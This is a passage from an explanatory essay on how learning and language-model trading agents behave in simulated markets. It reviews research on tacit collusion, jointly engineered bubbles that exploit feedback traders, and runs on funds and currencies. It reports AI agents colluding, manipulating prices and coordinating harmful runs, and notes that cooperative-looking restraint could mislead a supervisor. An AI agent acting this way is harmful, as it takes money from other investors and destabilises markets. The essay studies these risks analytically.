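The low-noise result partly supports the fourth premise. Agents with a longer-term objective reached a more restrained outcome without communicating or being told to. But the high-noise result means that restraint alone isn't evidence that a long-term objective is working. A developer who gave trading agents a high ρ and saw them trade gently might credit the objective for restraint that bad luck in training had caused.

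When the researchers increased the number of agents from two to nine, collusion weakened in both markets, although in the low-noise market the decline began only at around four agents. Liquidity improved and prices became more informative.

### Calmer trading and worse prices

This restraint makes prices calmer but less accurate. In the example, the asset is worth 2, and good news moves its price from 1 to 1.67 under competition but only to 1.50 under a cartel. The cartel's agents still push the price toward the asset's value, but they make less use of what they know, which is the information Hall's value traders try to work out.

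The paper measures how informative prices are by comparing the variation in the speculators' orders to the variation in the noise trader's orders, so prices are less informative when speculators place smaller orders. It measures mispricing as the average gap between price and value, which in the example is 0.33 under competition and 0.50 under a cartel.

Dou and colleagues find that collusion makes the market less liquid, measuring liquidity by how little of a noise trader's order the market maker has to absorb. But in the baseline market, price-driven investors absorb nearly all of the order flow, and the model's pricing formula gives a price impact of almost exactly 0.002 per unit whether or not the agents collude. Someone selling a large amount would hardly notice the difference. The simulations therefore give good evidence that collusion makes prices less accurate, but much weaker evidence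 that it makes large trades more expensive.

Each agent's table records only its own profits, with no entry for volatility or the condition of the market, and the agent returns to aggressive trading whenever the entries favour it. This counts against Rogelberg's (2025) claim, in the *Fortune* article *‘Artificial stupidity’ made AI trading bots spontaneously form cartels when left unsupervised*, that the bots implicitly understood that widespread aggressive trading could make the market more volatile. The argument for long-term objectives depends on something close to such an understanding.

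When restraint breaks down in this game, the agents compete in the ordinary way and prices become more accurate, whereas in Carlin and colleagues' game, traders race to sell alongside a trader in distress. These simulations never included a distressed seller, so they don't show that learning agents would hold back from selling alongside one.

Learning agents have also shown restraint in other financial games. At a 2025 workshop, the economist Hao Yang discussed the paper by Dou and colleagues and cited a study in which Q-learning market makers quoted prices to customers who might know more than they did. The market makers failed to undercut one another, so customers paid more than they would have under competition. The agents had no memory of past prices, so they couldn't have been punishing rivals for undercutting. Yang also cited his own work, in which Q-learning speculators attacked a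 currency less often and so set off fewer crises. He thinks a common cause is that Q-learners prefer safe choices to ones with higher but more volatile payoffs. That preference may help the public by making currency attacks rarer, but it may also harm customers by keeping market makers from offering better prices.

### Whether this counts as collusion

Brown (2025), in *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects to the Wharton paper's use of the word "collusion". He counted 322 uses of the word and its variants in 44 pages. He argues that collusion means a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, but the Wharton paper's abstract rules out agreement, communication and intent.

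Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour instead. The traders must together earn more than they would in the competitive equilibrium, and each must be able to gain in the short term by deviating at the others' expense. Both kinds of restraint meet this definition. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that over-pruning might not count as collusion as Calvano and colleagues use the term, because it results from a learning bias.

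Brown is right about the everyday meaning of the word, and a reader who sees "cartel" in a headline may imagine a plot. But the price-driven investors lose the same amount whether or not anyone intended it, and economists have long used "tacit collusion" for arrangements without an agreement.

The more useful distinction is between coordination and correlated behaviour, and the forced deviations help separate the two. The rival responded to them in the low-noise market, so the agents there were coordinating. It didn't respond in the high-noise market, so by this test over-pruning is correlated behaviour, in which both agents make the same mistake because they learn in the same way. The distinction isn't perfect, because each agent's orders affected the other's profits throughout training.

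In these experiments, the agents usually used the same algorithm with the same settings. In Wharton's interview with Dou and Goldstein, *AI-Powered Collusion in Financial Markets*, Goldstein says that similar algorithms make both kinds of collusion easier but aren't necessary for either.

### What such simulations can show

Training would take a very long time in a live market. If each period lasted one second, 20 million periods would take 3.4 years of US trading hours, and 50 billion would take about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that firms don't train their agents in live markets. Hedge funds often train execution strategies in simulated markets first, and the researchers could finish an experiment on their own computers in six hours or less.

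Yang doubts that this settles the matter. He asks whether traders train algorithms offline for so long, whether market conditions stay similar enough for the training to remain useful, and whether there is enough data. The two agents in these experiments learned together from the start, whereas rival firms would each train an agent privately against simulated rivals of their own. A price trigger works only if both agents have learned to interpret the same price moves in the same way, and agents trained separately might not have.

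The collusion doesn't seem to depend on the small table. Dou and colleagues report that agents with more information, such as a longer price history, colluded more through price triggers and earned higher profits. The results also held with finer grids of prices and orders, provided they adjusted the learning settings. Letting the market maker use Q-learning made little difference. But they leave agents with neural networks, which firms would probably use, to future work.

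The model's other participants are too passive. The price-driven investors lose about 108 every period for millions of periods, but never change their strategy or leave. In a real market, some would probably trade elsewhere, and the agents' profits would shrink. It is central to the first premise whether a trader that exploits others eventually drives them away, but this model assumes that they stay.

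The model also leaves out any other kind of lasting damage. Each period brings a new asset, whose value is unrelated to the last one's, and the same participants return. An agent's trade affects its future only through that period's price, which influences what both agents do next. A patient agent in this market can therefore learn to avoid retaliation but not to protect the market, because nothing it does can harm the market for long.

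Human traders might also keep learning agents from settling into less aggressive trading. Werner (2025) compared pricing algorithms with human sellers in the same simulated product market. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as algorithms replaced people. With three firms, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used them and the human sellers were inexperienced. If trading is similar, one or two learning agents among many experienced traders may do little to weaken competition.

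Goldstein is more confident. He says that concerns about external validity (whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory) are unlikely to arise with AI agents, because the agents don't know whether they are in an experiment. On the slides for the same talk, Goldstein (2026) says only that AI experiments are "less subject to" such concerns than experiments on people.

Q-learning agents can't change their behaviour because they know they are being studied, as people may. But an experiment can also mislead because the laboratory market differs from the real one, and that problem is at least as serious for software that learns everything it knows from its surroundings. When Dou and colleagues changed only the amount of noise, the same algorithm went from punishing deviations to ignoring them.

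## How planning agents come to create bubbles together

Each asset in Dou and colleagues' simulations lasts for a single period, so an agent cannot push up its price in one period and sell in a later one. When assets last longer, traders can create a bubble, in which the price climbs well above fundamental value because buyers expect to sell at a still higher price. An agent with a long-term objective might avoid starting a bubble, since the crash could damage the market it trades in. But it might also plan to profit by selling at the peak. Economists showed how informed traders can gain from bubbles long before AI agents began trading.

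### Buying ahead of the crowd

A traditional defence of speculation is that informed traders steady prices, because they make money by buying below value and selling above it. De Long, Shleifer and colleagues showed in *Positive Feedback Investment Strategies and Destabilizing Rational Speculation* (1990) that this defence can fail if the market contains feedback traders, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. A simple version of their model starts with a share that trades at $100.

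1. Informed traders learn that the share is worth $110, and they buy.
2. The news becomes public. Feedback traders see that the price has risen and buy too, which keeps the price above $110. The informed traders sell to them.
3. The share pays out its value of $110, and the feedback traders lose money.

Let f be the strength of feedback trading, meaning the number of dollars by which feedback traders push the price above value for each dollar it rose earlier. If the price first rises by x, it will be 110 + f · x once the feedback traders buy. The informed traders know this and compete to buy first, until the early price equals the later one. So x = 10 + f · x, which gives

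x = 10/(1 − f)

With f at 0.5, the price rises from $100 to $120 and then falls to $110. The peak is $112.50 with f at 0.2 and $150 with f at 0.8. Without the informed traders, the price would have stayed at $100 until the news came out and then gone straight to $110, because the feedback traders would have had no earlier rise to chase.

These informed traders care only about their wealth on the last date, like Shleifer and Vishny's arbitrageurs, so they already look as far ahead as the model goes. Each buys early, without coordinating with the others, because the feedback traders will buy later.

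### Riding a bubble

Informed traders could still end a bubble by selling once they noticed it, but they often don't. One reason, according to a Taipei Times (2019) article, is that they have limited means to bet against a bubble and may find it more worthwhile to ride it for a while.

Abreu and Brunnermeier (2003), in *Bubbles and Crashes*, add a problem of timing. In their model, traders discover one after another that a price is too high, and none of them knows how many others found out earlier. The bubble bursts only when enough of them have sold, and no single trader is big enough to burst it. Each trader risks missing further gains by selling too soon or being caught in the crash by selling too late.

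Suppose the price is rising 1% a week faster than cash earns interest, and a crash would take 20% off it. A trader does better to hold the asset as long as the chance of a crash that week is below about 5%. Every trader may therefore know that the price is too high and still hold. News that changes nothing about the asset's value can burst the bubble if it leads enough traders to sell at the same time.

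The bubble lasts here because the traders fail to coordinate. If they could all agree to sell on the day they noticed it, the bubble would end early, so better coordination among informed traders would make this market more stable.

### What the planning agents did

In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2026), coordination destabilises the market because the traders use it to create a bubble. Goldstein lists the study as a working paper.

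The market includes three groups of traders. A few informed speculators are each large enough to move the price. Feedback traders buy when the price rises and sell when it falls. Arbitrageurs want to correct the price, but constraints limit how much they can do.

The speculators in the experiments are reinforcement-learning agents with a planning module. Goldstein calls the simpler method from the earlier simulations "reactive Q-learning", because the agent only reacts to previous outcomes. The planning version, which he also calls "coupled Q-learning", gives the agent some structure for anticipating future events.

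The difference matters because an agent has to make a bad trade to start a bubble. Suppose a share is worth $110 and trades at that price. An agent that buys more pays above value, and profits only if feedback traders then push the price higher and it manages to sell to them. A reactive Q-learner's table can pass that profit back to the original purchase, one step at a time, but the agent first has to find the whole sequence by chance while exploring. With 15 order sizes to choose from, an agent picking at random chooses a particular sequence of four orders about once in 50,600 tries. Two agents both choose theirs at the same time about once in 2.6 billion tries. Many similar sequences would probably work too, so these odds are too pessimistic, but they suggest why looking ahead would help.

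The planning agents discovered the scheme without communicating. In the typical path Goldstein describes, the asset's value rises, the agents buy together until the price is well above that value, and they then wind down their positions as the price falls back to it. They profit from the feedback traders in the process. Neither competing speculators nor reactive Q-learners produced this path.

The scheme also works by pushing prices down. The agents sell together, feedback traders sell because the price is falling, and the agents buy back below the asset's value. Economists call this a negative bubble. It resembles the predatory selling in Brunnermeier and Pedersen's model, except that no trader has to be in financial distress beforehand.

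Dou reports that the agents settled on these destabilising strategies when feedback trading was strong. The formula from the older model gives a rough idea of why. When f is 0.1, news worth $10 pushes the price only $1.10 too high, which leaves little profit to share. When f is 0.8, the same news pushes the price $40 too high. But the formula describes competing traders in a much simpler market, so we can't use it to work out how strong feedback trading has to be in Dou's market.

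Some feedback traders in real markets are forced to follow price changes. A trader with a loss limit must sell after prices fall, and so must a fund whose lenders demand more collateral, as the LDI funds had to in 2022. Some trading software may also follow price changes, since the language-model traders in *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) chased rising prices during bubbles.

Better coordination among AI traders need not lead to bubbles. The programme for the American Economic Association's *AI, Labor and Finance* (2026) session includes an abstract by the same three researchers about AI arbitrageurs with noisy information. These agents could coordinate to profit from correcting a mispricing, which steadies the market, or collude to ride a bubble and then exit. The dominant kind of coordination depended on the market environment.

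The planning result is still a serious problem for the argument about long-term objectives. The first premise assumes that destabilising the market reduces the agent's future profit, but here the future profit comes from destabilising it. The agents' ability to see further ahead should have made them careful, but it made the scheme possible.

That ability is depth of planning, however, which is different from patience (a high discount factor, ρ). Neither Dou's abstract nor Goldstein's summary reports the agents' ρ, or whether more patient agents with the same planning module created larger bubbles. The experiments are therefore evidence about what planning makes possible, and claims about the effect of patience have to rest on theory for now.

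### Why the plan should fall apart

Joint manipulation is harder to sustain than ordinary collusion, and Dou identifies two obstacles.

The first is time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that suits everyone in advance no longer suits them when the time comes to carry it out. Suppose two speculators, A and B, both plan to sell on day 10. By day 9 the price is close to its peak, and A would do better to sell before B's sales push it down. B can foresee this and sell on day 8, A can foresee that and sell on day 7, and so on until neither buys in the first place. The temptation to sell early also grows with the bubble, because whoever sells second loses more.

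The second obstacle is weak punishment. If B still holds a lot of overpriced stock, A can punish B by selling everything and bursting the bubble. But if B breaks the plan at the start by never buying, no large bubble forms. B then has little to lose from a crash, and A would mostly hurt itself by dumping its own shares.

The speculators need a bubble large enough for the threat of punishment to deter them from selling early, but a larger bubble also gives each of them more reason to sell early. In ordinary collusion over prices or order sizes, by contrast, they could choose a modest arrangement and repeat it every period.

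The agents overcame this with what Dou calls compounded price-trigger rules. In the earlier simulations, a single large price move was enough to make both agents return to aggressive trading. Goldstein writes that the mechanism here somewhat resembles the earlier one, but that sustaining such complex behaviour takes more. Neither he nor Dou's abstract explains how the rules work.

To overcome both obstacles, a rule would have to respond to the price at more than one stage. A slower rise than expected could mean that an agent isn't buying, and an early fall could mean that one is selling. In either case, the others could refuse to join the next few bubbles. A compounded trigger might work this way, but the agents' actual rule may be different.

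### The manipulation game

A simple game shows the effect of patience. Suppose two speculators, A and B, regularly get a chance to create a bubble. Each can hold its position until the planned date or leave early. If both try to leave early, no bubble forms and they earn only their ordinary trading profits. The table lists A's profit first.

| | B holds to the planned date | B leaves early |
|---|---|---|
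| **A holds to the planned date** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **A leaves early** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

If the chance comes only once, each does better by leaving early whatever the other does, and there is no bubble. Repetition changes this in the same way as it did for predatory trading. If each speculator responds to an early exit by refusing to take part in any later bubble, holding is at least as good as leaving when

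ρ ≥ (6 − 4)/(6 − 2) = 0.5

In the predation game, where two traders earned 3 each by leaving each other's sales alone, mutual restraint also required a ρ of at least 0.5. The two thresholds are equal because of the numbers chosen, but patience sustains both arrangements for the same reason. A regulator therefore can't predict which arrangement to expect just from knowing that two agents both have a ρ of 0.9.

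Two agents could also maintain both arrangements at once. They would hold back whenever the other had to sell, take money from feedback traders together the rest of the time, and punish any betrayal by ending both arrangements. If they play both games each period, each earns 7 by cooperating, 11 by betraying the other in both games, and 3 after cooperation ends. The threshold is again 0.5. Seeing these agents spare each other in a crisis could mislead a supervisor into thinking they were good for the market.

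More patient speculators can sustain larger bubbles. If all later bubbles are of the usual size, they can sustain one up to 9 times as profitable as usual at a ρ of 0.9, and up to 19 times at a ρ of 0.95. The same limit applies to how much can be at stake before patient traders prey on a forced seller, so more patience also protects against larger shocks.

Weaker punishment raises the threshold. If the speculators could still earn 3 each after their arrangement broke down, instead of 2, they would need a ρ of at least 0.67. The wait between opportunities also matters, because ρ in this game is the discount factor from one bubble to the next. If a chance to create a bubble comes every 50 trading days, an agent that decides once a day needs a daily ρ of about 0.986 to reach the threshold of 0.5. An agent that cares only about the next few minutes would not find the scheme worthwhile, however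 well it could plan.

### Who could stop it

A trader outside the scheme could ruin it by selling short near the top. The speculators can't threaten to leave this trader out of the next bubble, since it never took part in the last one, so it matters that the arbitrageurs in Dou's market face constraints. With enough money and no position limits, the arbitrageurs would sell as soon as the price rose above the asset's value, leaving the speculators little to gain.

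In *Artificial Intelligence and the Brave New World in Finance*, a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's Jackson Hole symposium, Brunnermeier (2026) gives a reason to expect less resistance from human traders. Traders need some understanding of a price move to bet against it. If they can't tell why AI agents have moved a price, they will hesitate to take the other side, especially if they have short horizons and the price could go further from value before it returns.

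Brunnermeier also thinks that illiquid markets are cheap to manipulate, since small orders can move the price. If many agents take part, each may be too small for anyone to identify as the manipulator. He is deliberately exploring adverse scenarios, but expects AI's benefits to finance to outweigh the risks. He cites Dou, Goldstein and Ji for the claim that AI traders can manipulate prices this way, so his paper does not add separate experimental evidence.

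He points to a limit on how widely such results apply. He cites work by Anand and colleagues in which Q-learning algorithms coordinated more than language models, which behaved less predictably and less like one another. Language models may be less able to sustain a scheme that depends on several agents interpreting the same price moves the same way.

### Manipulation without a partner

One large agent may not need partners. In *Square-Root Price Impact Is Necessary for Endogenous Manipulation Cycles in Learning-Agent Markets*, Zhou, Chen and Wei (2026) simulated a single institutional agent trading against 20,000 retail traders who tend to copy one another. They improved the agent's strategy with an evolutionary method, which keeps the best-performing versions and varies them. The agent found a way to profit from repeated price cycles. A lone agent has no partner to betray it, so neither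 of Dou's obstacles arises in the same form.

The cycles depended on how price impact grows with order size. In this model, impact grows with the square root of order size, so an order four times as large moves the price only twice as far. When the researchers made impact proportional to order size, the cycles disappeared and the retail market was stable.

The shape of price impact could matter. Suppose an order for n shares permanently moves the price by √n cents. An agent that buys 100 shares one at a time raises the price by $1, but if it then sells all 100 in one order, the price falls by only 10 cents. This is an extreme case, because real price impact fades and other traders would exploit such a gap. Carlin and colleagues' model and the earlier simulations by Dou and colleagues both use proportional impact, under which the purchases and the sale would move the price equally far.

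Zhou and colleagues also found that the cycles continued when the retail traders stopped copying one another. In Dou's model, by contrast, the destabilising strategies emerged when feedback trading was strong. These results don't contradict each other, because the two models are built so differently, but it would be unwise to assume that a market with few feedback traders is safe.

Human-directed trading can raise similar suspicions. In an interim order of July 2025, India's securities regulator, SEBI, accused the US trading firm Jane Street of manipulating an index of bank shares. It alleged that the firm bought shares and futures heavily in the morning to lift the index, built up a larger options position that would gain if the index fell, and later sold what it had bought. Jane Street denied manipulation, described its trading as ordinary arbitrage and appealed in September 2025. The order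 is provisional and concerns trading that people directed, so it is not evidence about what learning agents do. If trading of the kind SEBI alleged is profitable, though, a manipulator doesn't have to wait for feedback traders to follow, because it can accept a loss on the trades that move the price when it has a bigger bet elsewhere.

### Whether the victims come back

Feedback traders who lose money in every bubble might eventually change their habits or run out of funds. A patient manipulator would then have a reason to protect the profits they provide. In the manipulation game, each speculator earns 4 from a full-sized bubble, 2 from ordinary trading and 2 from the feedback traders. To model their departure, suppose each full-sized bubble drives away a tenth of the feedback traders, so the profit from them shrinks by a tenth each time. A bubble half as big would earn each speculator only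 1 from them, but would drive none away.

| Discount factor from one bubble to the next | Total taken from feedback traders with full-sized bubbles | Total with half-sized bubbles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 10 |
| 0.95 | 13.8 | 20 |

When the discount factor ρ is above about 0.91, the speculators earn more by keeping their bubbles small. This partly supports the optimists' prediction, since patience makes the agents less destructive out of self-interest. But they don't stop creating bubbles, because a small bubble earns more than none at every discount factor, as long as it makes some profit and doesn't drive the feedback traders away.

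## Whether AI investors avoid runs

In a single round of the predation game or the manipulation game, a trader earns more by betraying the other, whatever the other does. A run is more like the earlier fund example, in which each agent does best by matching the other. Everyone staying is therefore an equilibrium even if the agents are impatient, so the third premise holds. But everyone leaving is also an equilibrium, so whether AI investors avoid runs depends on the fourth premise.

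### The better outcome and the safer one

Suppose two investors, A and B, have money in a fund. Either can take out 7 today. An investor who stays gets 10 if the other stays too, and nothing if the other leaves.

| | B stays | B leaves |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays** | 10, 10 | 0, 7 |
| **A leaves** | 7, 0 | 7, 7 |

Each investor gets more if both stay than if both leave, so both staying is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. Both leaving is risk-dominant, because leaving is the better choice for an investor who has no idea what the other will do. If A thinks B is equally likely to stay or leave, staying is worth 5 on average and leaving is worth 7. A should stay only if it thinks the chance of B staying is above 70%. If investors could take out only 4, this threshold would drop to 40%, and both staying would be risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant.

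### A fund with 30 active investors

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, put AI agents into a larger version of this game. The European Central Bank published their working paper in May 2026. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can redeem their shares early and 20 never do. An investor who redeems gets 1. To raise that money in a hurry, the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25, so every redemption costs the remaining investors something. An investor who stays gets

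2θ · (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W)

Here W is the number of investors who redeem, and θ is the strength of the fund's investments, between 0 and 1.

When θ is 0.55, staying pays 1.10 if nobody redeems and 0.72 if all 29 other active investors do. Staying beats redeeming as long as no more than 13 others redeem. Redeeming is best whatever the others do when θ is below 0.50, and staying is always best when θ is above about 0.76. Between these values, everyone staying and everyone redeeming are both equilibria, although everyone would earn more if they all stayed.

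This holds only if all the investors know θ exactly. The theory of global games, which Morris and Shin used in their model of loss limits, covers the case where they don't. Suppose each investor has its own estimate of θ, which may be up to 0.05 too high or too low.

1. An investor whose estimate is below 0.50 redeems, because staying would pay less than 1 on average even if nobody else redeemed.
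2. An investor with an estimate of 0.51 would stay if nearly everyone else did. But about 12 of the other 29 probably have estimates below 0.50 and will redeem. With θ at 0.51, staying is worthwhile only if no more than three do, so this investor redeems too.
3. An investor with a slightly higher estimate can work this out and redeems as well, and so on upwards. The same reasoning runs downwards from investors whose estimates are so high that they would stay whatever the others did.

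The two chains of reasoning meet at an estimate of about 0.57. An investor with exactly that estimate considers every number of redemptions from 0 to 29 equally likely, and averaged over those 30 cases, staying pays the same as redeeming. In the only remaining equilibrium, investors with lower estimates redeem and those with higher estimates stay. Some runs are still needless, because investors with estimates between 0.50 and 0.57 redeem even though they would have earned more if they had all stayed.

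### What the AI investors did

Anand and colleagues trained 30 Q-learners together for 500,000 rounds, and ran the training 25 times. They also gave the same written description of the fund, including the payoff formula, to 30 separate copies of R1, a 2025 reasoning model from DeepSeek, and told each copy to maximise its return. Each copy decided once, without contact with the others, and the researchers repeated this three times.

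In one version of the game, the fund can default. Its investments return 2 with probability θ and nothing otherwise, so the average return is still 2θ. The change shouldn't matter to investors who care only about average profit.

| What investors face | Theory | Q-learners | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| θ known, no default risk | All stay or all redeem when θ is between 0.50 and 0.76 | All redeem below about 0.56 and all stay above it | Some redeem and some stay between 0.50 and 0.76 |
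| θ known, default risk | The same | Mass redemption until θ is about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default risk |
| Estimates within 0.01 of θ, no default risk | Switch at about 0.57 | Close to theory | Close to theory |
| Estimates within 0.05 of θ, no default risk | Gradual switch around 0.57 | More redemptions than theory predicts | Close to theory |

Without default risk, the Q-learners settled on the risk-dominant outcome. They switched between staying and redeeming at the point where both pay the same if each of the other 29 investors chooses at random with equal odds. They probably settled there because all the agents chose mostly at random early in training, so each one first learned against rivals who were choosing that way.

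The Q-learners coordinated almost perfectly, but when θ was between 0.50 and 0.56 they coordinated on a run. With θ at 0.55, each got 1 when all could have had 1.10. In the Stanford Digital Economy Lab interview *Does artificial intelligence pose a threat to financial stability?* (2025), Kazinnik says such agents often coordinate "on the wrong thing". The run is a counterexample to the fourth premise, and it happened without manipulation, a forced seller or a conflict of interest among the agents.

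### The hot stove effect

Default risk made the Q-learners far more likely to run. When θ is 0.8, the fund defaults one time in five. Staying is then worth 1.6 on average if everyone stays and about 1.05 if the other 29 investors redeem, so an investor who cares about average profit should never redeem. The Q-learners first learned to stay, but later gradually went back to redeeming.

Anand and colleagues attribute this to the hot stove effect, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove will also avoid cold ones.

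The agents' learning rate α was 0.1, so each default cut the table entry for staying by a tenth. If the entry starts at 1.6, five defaults in a row reduce it to 0.94, below the entry of 1 for redeeming, and the agent starts to redeem. Five consecutive defaults occur only about once in 3,000 attempts, but the agents played hundreds of thousands of rounds. As with over-pruning in Dou and colleagues' simulations, the entry then remains too low because the agent rarely tries staying again (less than 1% of the time by the end of training).

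A default hits all the agents that stayed at once, and each agent that then switches to redeeming lowers the return from staying for the others. The run is therefore partly coordination and partly correlated behaviour, because the agents draw the same wrong lesson from the same defaults. This error lowers their profits, whereas over-pruning raised them.

The size of the loss strongly affects when the agents redeem. When a default left investors with 0.75 instead of nothing, and the researchers adjusted the good outcome to keep the average return the same, the switching point fell by about 0.2. The agents no longer redeemed when staying was best whatever the others did. The researchers also made redemption risky by letting all the investors redeem, so that the fund could run out of cash before paying everyone. This raised the switching point to about 0.95, because a mass redemption left nothing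 for those who stayed, while those who redeemed still had a chance of being paid.

Agents that never stopped exploring would keep correcting their estimates. Anand and colleagues consider endless exploration unrealistic because it is expensive. That is true with real money, but a firm could keep exploring in a simulator. They also think slower learning only postponed the problem, but at the lowest learning rate they tried, the agents were still staying invested when the experiment ended.

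### Language models that expect different things

The language models didn't have this problem, because they worked out the average return instead of learning it from a series of gains and losses. They had trouble with the middle range, where the right choice depends on what others will do. Anand and colleagues used another language model to sort the investors' written reasoning by what each expected of the others. When θ was 0.55, investors who expected everyone to choose the better outcome stayed. Investors redeemed if they expected the others to play safe, assumed the others were equally likely to stay or redeem, or prepared for the worst case.

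The AI investors had all read the same text, at a setting meant to remove randomness from their answers. They had not made arithmetic mistakes either. In the version with default risk, the researchers checked how many redemptions each investor thought it could tolerate, and the answers were almost exactly right (20 when θ was 0.60, for instance). The text gave the investors no reason to prefer one expectation to another, and tiny numerical differences between runs of the model were enough to lead them to different ones.

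When Anand and colleagues removed every mention of a fund and called the choices "Action A" and "Action B", fewer of the models chose the equivalent of redeeming. The researchers suggest, but did not test, that talk of money makes the models more cautious because tuning them with human feedback has made them averse to risk.

The models' expectations converged when they had private estimates. Every investor now assumed that the others would redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold, and calculated that threshold. The results matched the theory closely overall, but not exactly in every round. In one round with θ at 0.55, 16 of the 30 investors redeemed, while the paper's formula gives an average of 21 or 22.

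It is unclear how far this result would carry over to a real fund. The researchers told the models how the estimates were distributed, and investors in a real fund aren't told this about each other's information. The description also makes the game look like a textbook global game, and some of the models recognised it as one. The researchers tried other wordings only for the case in which everyone knows θ.

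Kazinnik considers language models the safer choice if stability is the main goal. That seems right for this game, since the language models ran less often than the Q-learners when the fund could default. But they avoided a full run in the middle range only because they disagreed, whereas the argument for long-term objectives is that agents would coordinate to avoid one.

### When the safe choice prevents a crisis

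Yang (2024), in *AI Coordination and Self-fulfilling Financial Crises*, studied a game in which the cautious choice prevents a crisis, unlike in the fund, where the cautious choice is to leave and leaving causes one. Two speculators decide whether to attack a currency whose exchange rate a government is trying to hold fixed. An attack costs 18 and, if it succeeds, pays θ, which here measures the pressure on the currency. When θ is between 18 and 100, an attack is profitable only if both speculators take part, so the game has two equilibria, one in which both attack and one in which neither does.

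The outcome in which both speculators attack is payoff-dominant for them, though it is a crisis for everyone else. It is also risk-dominant when θ is above 36, because a 50% chance of winning 36 just covers the cost of attacking.

Yang trained pairs of Q-learners that had no memory of earlier rounds, running 1,000 separate sessions for each setting. When θ was the same in every round, the agents nearly always ended up attacking if θ was well above 36 and rarely did if it was below. Yang compares this with an experiment in which people playing a similar game coordinated on the risky choice only about 12% of the time.

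He then gave each agent its own noisy signal of θ, which changed every round. The table shows the signal above which speculators attacked, so a lower number means more attacks. The figures for people come from a laboratory experiment by Szkup and Trevino that Yang used as a benchmark.

| Standard deviation of the noise in each signal | Theory | Q-learners | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36 | 36 | 28 |
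| 10 | 28 | 34 | 40 |
| 20 | 18 | 27 | 36 |

This explains why Yang's results can sound contradictory. When signals are noisy, Q-learners attack less often than theory predicts, which Yang emphasised at the 2025 workshop, but they can also be more dangerous than people, which the paper emphasises. With accurate signals, people attacked more readily than the Q-learners did.

The Q-learners held back from attacking the currency for much the same reason that they ran on the fund. When an agent's attack fails because its partner didn't join, the agent lowers its estimate of the value of attacking and may stop trying. This depends strongly on the learning rate. With the noisiest signals, agents with a learning rate of 0.01 attacked when the signal was above 27, while agents with a rate of 0.1 attacked only when it was above 63. In both games, slower learners were more willing to take the risky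 action, so a regulator who required slow learning would make runs on the fund less likely but attacks on the currency more likely.

Yang also claims that the agents can coordinate on irrelevant news. When both agents saw only the same meaningless number, they attacked regardless of its value. But they seem to have ignored the number rather than coordinated on it. The average value of θ was 50, well above 36, so attacking every time was reasonable for agents with no useful information.

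### Faster and more complete runs

Danielsson and Uthemann (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, use a theoretical model to study what happens when AI investors are better informed and faster than people. In the model, staying costs c and pays b if there is no crisis. A crisis happens when the share of investors who run exceeds the financial system's resilience, which they also call θ. An investor on the borderline thinks that any share from none to all is equally likely to run, so it puts the probability of no crisis at θ. Staying is worthwhile if b · θ is at least c, so investors run when θ is below the threshold c/b. If b is four times c, they run when the system could not survive a quarter of them leaving.

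Better information doesn't move this threshold, but it makes investors' behaviour around it more abrupt. When signals are vague, some investors run early and others late as conditions get worse, whereas with precise signals nearly all of them stay until the threshold and then run. One benefit of precise signals is that fewer investors run when the system is sound.

Shared information can restore multiple equilibria. The argument for a single threshold depends on investors having different estimates. If AI systems learn from the same data with similar methods, their estimates may be so alike that each system can again justify either staying or running, depending on what it expects the others to do.

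Speed raises the threshold itself. Danielsson and Uthemann suppose that AI investors who decide to run always get out, while people succeed only with probability p. If a share μ of investors is AI, the threshold is

θ* = (c/b) · [(1 − μ)p + μ]

Suppose c/b is 0.25 and p is 0.6. A run then begins when resilience falls below 0.15 if no investors are AI, below 0.20 if half are, and below 0.25 if all are. The threshold rises because AI investors can leave more easily than people, which makes staying more dangerous for everyone else. AI investors in this formula are no more fearful than people.

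Danielsson and Uthemann expect crises that once took days or weeks to unfold in minutes or hours. That is plausible, given how quickly the E-mini fell in 2010, but it doesn't follow from their equations, which don't include how long a crisis takes. They also assume that AI investors choose rationally, but the Q-learners in the fund didn't. If AI investors redeem even when staying invested is the best choice regardless of what others do, the danger is greater than this model implies.

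### What a longer horizon would change

None of this work tests agents with a long-term objective. In both experiments, the Q-learners' updates had no term for future rewards, which is equivalent to a discount factor (ρ) of 0. The Q-learners played many thousands of rounds, but only as training for a one-off decision, and no agent could reward or punish another for its earlier actions. The language models each made only one decision.

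Making the agents in these experiments more patient would probably have changed little. An agent's action in one round did not affect the condition of the fund or the currency in the next, so later rewards would have been the same for either action. A higher ρ would have added the same amount to both table entries and left the agent's choice unchanged.

Patience can matter only if a run affects what investors earn later. Suppose the two investors in the first example expect to earn 10 in every later period, which is worth 90 today when ρ is 0.9. A run here means that at least one of them leaves. The next table shows the minimum probability A must assign to B staying for A to stay too.

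| What happens after a run | Chance needed with ρ at 0 | Chance needed with ρ at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The fund closes, and neither can invest elsewhere | 70% | 7% |
| Both carry on investing as before | 70% | 70% |
| Whoever left carries on, but anyone who stayed is ruined | 70% | 97% |

If both investors lose all future returns when the fund closes, a patient investor will stay even if it thinks the other will almost certainly leave. This case best supports the view that long-term objectives prevent runs, because patience makes staying risk-dominant as well as payoff-dominant. Both investors leaving is still an equilibrium, but agents that behave as Anand and colleagues' Q-learners did without default risk would probably avoid it.

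However, most investors can move their money to another fund or market, and then patience makes no difference. Patience makes runs more likely when being caught in one would put the investor out of business. Danielsson and Uthemann think financial institutions are often in this position, and that in a crisis they switch abruptly from seeking profit to trying to survive. An AI agent whose operator would switch it off after one large loss is in the same position. The more it values its future profits, the surer it has to be that everyone else will stay before it stays too.

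## How language-model traders behave in simulated markets

The language models in the redemption game each made one decision and never saw the result. Traders in a market see their profits and losses and trade again, so the fourth premise also needs evidence from language models that trade over many rounds. Experiments with Q-learners can't provide that evidence, because a language-model trader takes its objective from a prompt and has habits learned from human writing, including finance textbooks and accounts of past bubbles. Many firms may also use the same few models, so their traders could reason alike without communicating.

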